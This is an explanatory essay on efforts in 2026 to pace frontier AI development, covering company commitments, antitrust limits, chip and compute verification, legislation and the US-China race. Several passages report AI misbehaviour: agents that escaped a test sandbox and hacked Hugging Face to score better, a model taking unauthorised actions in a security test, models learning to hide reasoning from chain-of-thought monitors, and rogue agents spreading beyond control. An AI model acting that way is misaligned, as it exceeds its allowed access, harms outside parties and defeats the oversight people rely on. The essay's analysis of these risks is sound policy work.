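Anthropic made the first offer in June, in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process of AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. The company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nobody could yet meet that condition, because there was no system for checking that the others had stopped. Anthropic promised research to help build one. It thought a pause by one company would mostly change who was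 in front.

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made it easier for people from rival companies to sign.

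In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked for AI development to slow down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, and thought that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

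The plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow down. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown and that Altman stressed progress would still be rapid.

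President Trump objected the day after the essay appeared. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). But on 29 September he had six companies sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

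Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes five principles for legislation. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the detail. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. To pace development, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

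Anthropic also announced two steps of its own. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. It had also delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay.

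| Who | Commitment in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably do (June) | Condition not met |
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators (September) | Evaluators at work |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators (September) | Agreements with four organisations |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, audits and board oversight (September) | Voluntary |
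| Anthropic | 14-day wait (November) | Adopted as an experiment |
| Anthropic | Later pretraining (November) | Moved from November to January |

### How much time do these steps buy?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the model behind his estimate probably understates the effect a little. Both could be right, because a company can give up much of its commercial lead and still add little to the time available for safety if its researchers keep working on other things while the training run is delayed.

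The waiting period has a larger effect in Lifland's model. If Anthropic kept its wait at 14 days throughout the automation of AI research, full automation would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay it by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These delays are medians of very wide ranges. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's wait could get longer.

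Short waits also give companies less reason to cheat. A company that breaks a 14-day wait gains at most two weeks on each model, whereas one that trains secretly during a year-long pause could get far ahead.

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy such steps in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits who chose it for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. A norm can work this way without a pact, because companies that ignore it risk losing good staff. OpenAI's quick promise to accept evaluators fits this idea, but accepting evaluators burdens a company much less than a long delay would.

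Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading shows little about how investors would react if a rival took the lead.

Anthropic tries to stay ahead of its rivals in order to pull them towards better practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that this is a worthwhile trade-off, because it also pulls them towards superintelligence. Amodei admits the tension but thinks the company's record justifies the approach.

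### Why a binding pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, usually including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning that they won't consider any justification. A joint pause by AI developers looks very like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

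Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers are told and stop work on similar models. They resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves:

| Form of the pause | Antitrust risk | Would rivals have to stop? |
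|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | No |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still limits another's output | Yes, under their own contracts |
| The companies sign a binding agreement with each other | High, because a court may find it illegal per se | Yes |

Features such as a duty to notify rivals, monitoring and penalties for cheating would make a pause hold. The same features helped price-fixing cartels last, and a prosecutor would use them to prove that an agreement existed.

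Even a court that applied the rule of reason might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

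A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop when its models crossed specified thresholds, the developers would be complying with the law, not conspiring. Congress did something similar with cigarette advertising, banning it from broadcast instead of exempting the companies' own agreement from antitrust law.

Felstead sees little sign of such a law. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reconsidering their guidance on collaboration between competitors. They could explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

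Antitrust law is not a reason for a company to avoid acting alone. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, and Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to delay its own model.

### What would inspectors have to check?

An agreement on pacing would need checks on computing power, training runs and how companies use AI in their own research. Computing power is the easiest to check, because the largest data centres are big buildings that use a lot of electricity.

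California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of that size therefore takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, so a new site built for the purpose would be hard to hide. But a developer that already had a million such chips could do the run on 3 per cent of them, and a satellite would see nothing unusual.

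To catch this, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights they hold, and that developers keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the run to check that the recorded training produces those fingerprints.

They would not have to examine every chip. If a share *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is

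1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 3 per cent of a million chips took part in a training run, inspectors who sample 100 chips have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. A run a hundredth of the size would need only about 290 chips, and inspectors would have to sample about 10,000 for the same chance. Smaller runs matter more as researchers learn to get the same capability from less computation. The method also assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are and that nobody has tampered with the records.

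*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for governments to check large-scale AI work. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A government could eventually combine them so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined attacker. It would also have to protect military and commercial secrets, and the difficulty of doing so has prevented many arms treaties.

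Automated research is the hardest to check, because companies can switch the same chips and models from serving customers to improving the next model from one hour to the next. Companies have also long used AI for routine work such as writing code to filter data. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement is a spectrum, so a waiting period needs a clear rule about which uses count.

Some AI companies already let outside evaluators see part of their internal work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a similar arrangement with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential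 information and ask for delays in publication.

Neither arrangement lets the Chinese government see what American companies are doing, or the American government see what Chinese companies are doing. In its June essay, Anthropic accepts that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. It cites the INF Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but notes that such verification systems took decades to build.

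### The law in late 2026

States have passed the main US laws aimed specifically at frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These requirements may expose a reckless company, but they do not limit how fast anyone can develop AI.

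The federal government has done less. A draft executive order would have given it 90 days to review powerful new models before release. President Trump put off signing it after industry objected, and the version he signed in June allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and make testing mandatory.

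Congress was still divided and inactive in September, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The strictest bill before it, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI. Amodei supports three narrower bills that would help restrain China, including the Chip Security Act. As introduced in 2025, that bill would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location, which could also help inspectors under a future treaty.

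China already makes companies register public chatbots and submit them for a security assessment. In November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. None of these measures commits China, Europe and the United States to developing AI at the same pace.

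The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. He has also ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

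### Are the companies writing their own rules?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to suit themselves, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). From the opposite political side, Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

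A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gives critics some support. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it had worded this last part badly and would rewrite it.

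The November principles are stricter. They would let the government block models through an administrative process, leave states free to go further in most areas, and keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. A waiting period would also most disadvantage the companies with the best models, including Anthropic. For these reasons, regulatory capture is a poor description of the whole plan, though the principles are not yet a bill and Anthropic's lobbyists may settle for less. Sacks has interests of his own, since he was among those who objected to the 90-day review.

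Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks voluntary evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. Evaluators who earn much less than the staff around them may also hope for a job at the company. The right to publish gives METR some independence, but a company that let evaluators in voluntarily can still decline to renew the arrangement, a choice that Amodei's proposed law would remove.

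### Can the United States slow down without China?

Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, fear that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* argues that the race cannot slow down and describes Anthropic's June proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

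Amodei shares part of this concern. The November essay rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Amodei thinks that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that export controls on chips can help preserve its lead. Slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", in the words of the September essay, would give up little strategic advantage.

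Lifland objects that the American lead allows far too little time. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. The pause is meant to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious. If China proved determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

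Even without a treaty, the American lead is probably long enough to cover the delay of roughly two months that Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait, but it is not long enough to cover a delay of many years. How much can be done without China therefore depends largely on how much time safety research needs, and Amodei and Lifland disagree about that more than they disagree about China.

Export controls may also make a treaty harder to reach. They give American companies more time, but Chinese leaders could see a joint limit on the speed of AI development as a way to make a temporary American lead permanent, much as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan. If so, American negotiators might have to offer access to chips in return for inspections, which Amodei's plan rules out for now because it requires both export controls and cooperation.

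## Could technology, dominance, exhaustion or disaster end the AI race?

In December 2026, neither technology, dominance, exhaustion nor disaster looked close to ending the race. Developers did not know how to make much more capable systems safe, however much they spent, and their models were improving faster than a year earlier. American and Chinese developers were only months apart. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars, but some of its rivals could pay for AI out of other profits. A hacking incident in July led OpenAI to pause some of its training, and Anthropic paused some too, but only for a few weeks.

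### What does caution cost?

If safety measures required no extra resources, developers would have no reason to skimp on them, just as every fish farmer would fit a one-cent filter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that since July the company has required AI monitoring of its stronger models whenever they use tools in testing or in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. This monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it checks.

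A developer that monitored everything this way would get 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent, as much work from the same chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), how fast the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing. If a developer's own supply grew at that rate, an extra 20 per cent would take

9 × log₂(1.2) ≈ 2.4 months

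to arrive. The monitoring would therefore set the developer back by about ten weeks, once. Companies that are a few months apart would feel this, but most could survive it. The figure leaves out the engineering work, which OpenAI says was costly and delayed its research.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody has a reliable filter. In September OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Rewarding good behaviour during training works well on average, but depends on trainers having covered the right situations. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of their training in other ways. Developers can also train a model on examples of good conduct, but enough later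 training on difficult goals can teach it to rationalise departing from those examples.

OpenAI's main way of checking its models is to read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. The company tries not to reward or punish this text, so that models are less likely to learn to hide anything in it. Pachocki says the method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

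There has been some progress. Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, significantly better aligned than an earlier model. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, a protection that disappears as models improve, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training.

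Pachocki hopes that automated researchers will help to solve alignment, but they could also speed up everything else. OpenAI's position, as Pachocki describes it, is a multipolar trap. Pachocki writes that the company is working towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but also that greatly accelerating AI research may not be the right choice for researchers collectively.

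### Could progress level off?

A lasting plateau in capabilities would remove the most dangerous reason to race, which is the hope of a decisive lead. Companies would still compete for customers, but mostly on price and reliability.

No plateau was visible in 2026. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it examined.

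The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data and staff interviews. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck to prevent more of it over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

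A plateau also might not last, since the single new method behind reasoning models more than doubled the pace. And it would help only if it came before AI could cause an irreversible disaster, and nobody can choose when it comes.

### Can one country get far enough ahead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for dominance in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies had to build it first. He expected the American government to take over the work in a national project, and a congressional commission recommended something similar later that year. A long lead was also supposed to help with safety, because a country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could spend several months making its AI safe. Export controls on chips are meant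 to lengthen the lead.

The Trump administration uses the same fear to argue against slowing down. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The 2 per cent figure is from early 2025, and China had still not overtaken the United States by December 2026.

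But a lead of a few months may matter more than it used to. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a developer six months ahead leads by 7 points. If progress doubled in speed, a six-month lead would be 14 points. By comparison, about 10 points separate o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model of September 2024, from the much stronger o3 of April 2025.

Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. However, much of the research on this concerns environmental rules, and OpenAI's account of its new safeguards suggests that some precautions slow developers down. Supporters of those precautions therefore have to argue that they are worth the delay.

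In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of such a race could dominate the losers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) They think racing would make nuclear war and loss of control more likely and leave safety researchers less time. They also think cooperation could bring most of the same benefits. In their later article with Rendall, they cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it becomes decisive. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a government that feared a first strike might be quick to attack in a crisis, even if its fear was mistaken.

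### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that rivals would not wait for one country to win. If a state made a bid for dominance through AI, others could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and says it already describes the position of the great powers. To keep the situation stable, it suggests that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and let rivals inspect some of their work.

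Deterrence by sabotage requires a state to act before its rival has done any harm, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubt that governments could see a rival's progress clearly enough, or be confident that sabotage would stop it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, also question the nuclear comparison.

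To stop a project, a rival must notice it in time, be willing to act, and succeed when it acts. If the chance at each step is 70 per cent, the rival stops the project only 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). Even at 90 per cent per step, more than a quarter of such projects would get through.

Sabotage can also make a target more determined. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to begin a secret weapons programme. An AI project would be easier to hide than a reactor, and an attack on it could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat of sabotage may still make a government hesitate to start an open national project. If it held everyone back for years, it would work as a tense pause.

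### If the money runs short

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Revenue had almost tripled in a year. If it kept tripling every year while costs stayed the same, OpenAI would break even in

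12 × ln(2.09) / ln(3) ≈ 8 months.

Neither condition looks secure. OpenAI keeps buying more computing power, but its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Fortune reported in August that the company's data centre deal with Nvidia was $145 billion smaller than earlier reports suggested.

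Sales across the industry had been growing much faster earlier in the year. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. One company could therefore have a bad year while its closest rival did well.

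A funding shortage would probably reduce the number of AI developers before it ended the race. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, while OpenAI depends on investors. If OpenAI failed, its rivals could hire its researchers and rent its data centres. Having fewer competitors might still make the race less dangerous, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But a company running out of money would have a strong incentive to release a model early or spend less on monitoring.

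Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI. A crash would hurt so many voters that the US government could also decide to rescue the industry, much as lenders once kept Germany building warships.

Chips and electricity set limits that no investor can waive. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each year is growing 2.5-fold, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In September the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to the group's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If the largest site's power had to grow 2.5-fold a year too, it would need

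946 × 2.5³ ≈ 14,800 megawatts

after three years, or about as much as fifteen large nuclear reactors produce. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real requirement should be lower, but growth at this rate cannot continue for long.

A shortage of chips or electricity would slow every developer without a treaty or inspectors, though companies that already had chips would slow less than those still waiting for them. The effect might also be smaller than expected. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so developers may keep finding ways to get more from the chips they have. New factories and power stations would eventually let the race speed up again, as good harvests paid for Russia's rearmament after 1909.

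### What the July incident changed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes OpenAI officials as caught unaware, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there had been earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI investigated and found that its training might have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

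OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety. The break-in was not the only reason. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in.

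Anthropic said in mid-August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it revealed it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

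The incident was a mild warning compared with earlier disasters. Nobody died, and experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate it probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's spending that quarter. Yet the incident led two fierce rivals to interrupt their work and helped to prompt the employees' letter on pacing. As with the *Exxon Valdez*, people already had proposals ready when it happened.

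The incident did not stop the competition. OpenAI released Astra about six weeks after disclosing the break-in. METR found Anthropic's twofold speed-up between mid-August and late October. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Amodei called for a slowdown during that period. Each company decided for itself when it had done enough to resume.

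In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI.

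Such departures attract attention, and fear of more can restrain a company. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI would have lost more researchers without its pause. But once worried employees leave, they can no longer object from inside, and their replacements may worry less.

### Would a bigger warning come in time?

A worse accident would create more pressure for binding rules. Whether governments could write them in time depends on how long AI takes to progress from causing damage that people can repair to causing damage that they cannot. Past disasters give some idea of how long rules take:

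| Disaster or near miss | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, April 1912 | Safety convention signed, January 1914 | 21 months |
| *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement, June 1963 | 8 months |

If agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, as Amodei feared in September, there would be time to agree on a hotline but not on rules as demanding as those for lifeboats or oil tankers. Faster AI research would leave even less time, since doubling its speed would shorten a two-year gap to one year.

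Developers have tried to create their own warnings by naming in advance the abilities that should make them more careful, but these warnings can be as hard to recognise as any other. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

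A serious accident could also speed up the race. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against dangerous AI, and an attack by a rogue system would make that argument more persuasive. The Cuban missile crisis likewise gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more missiles. An accident involving one country's AI might convince the other that it needed a stronger system.

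Not every large accident would have a clear end, either. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond anyone's control. Unlike an oil spill, which stops when the tanker is empty, these agents could keep spreading while governments argued about what to do.
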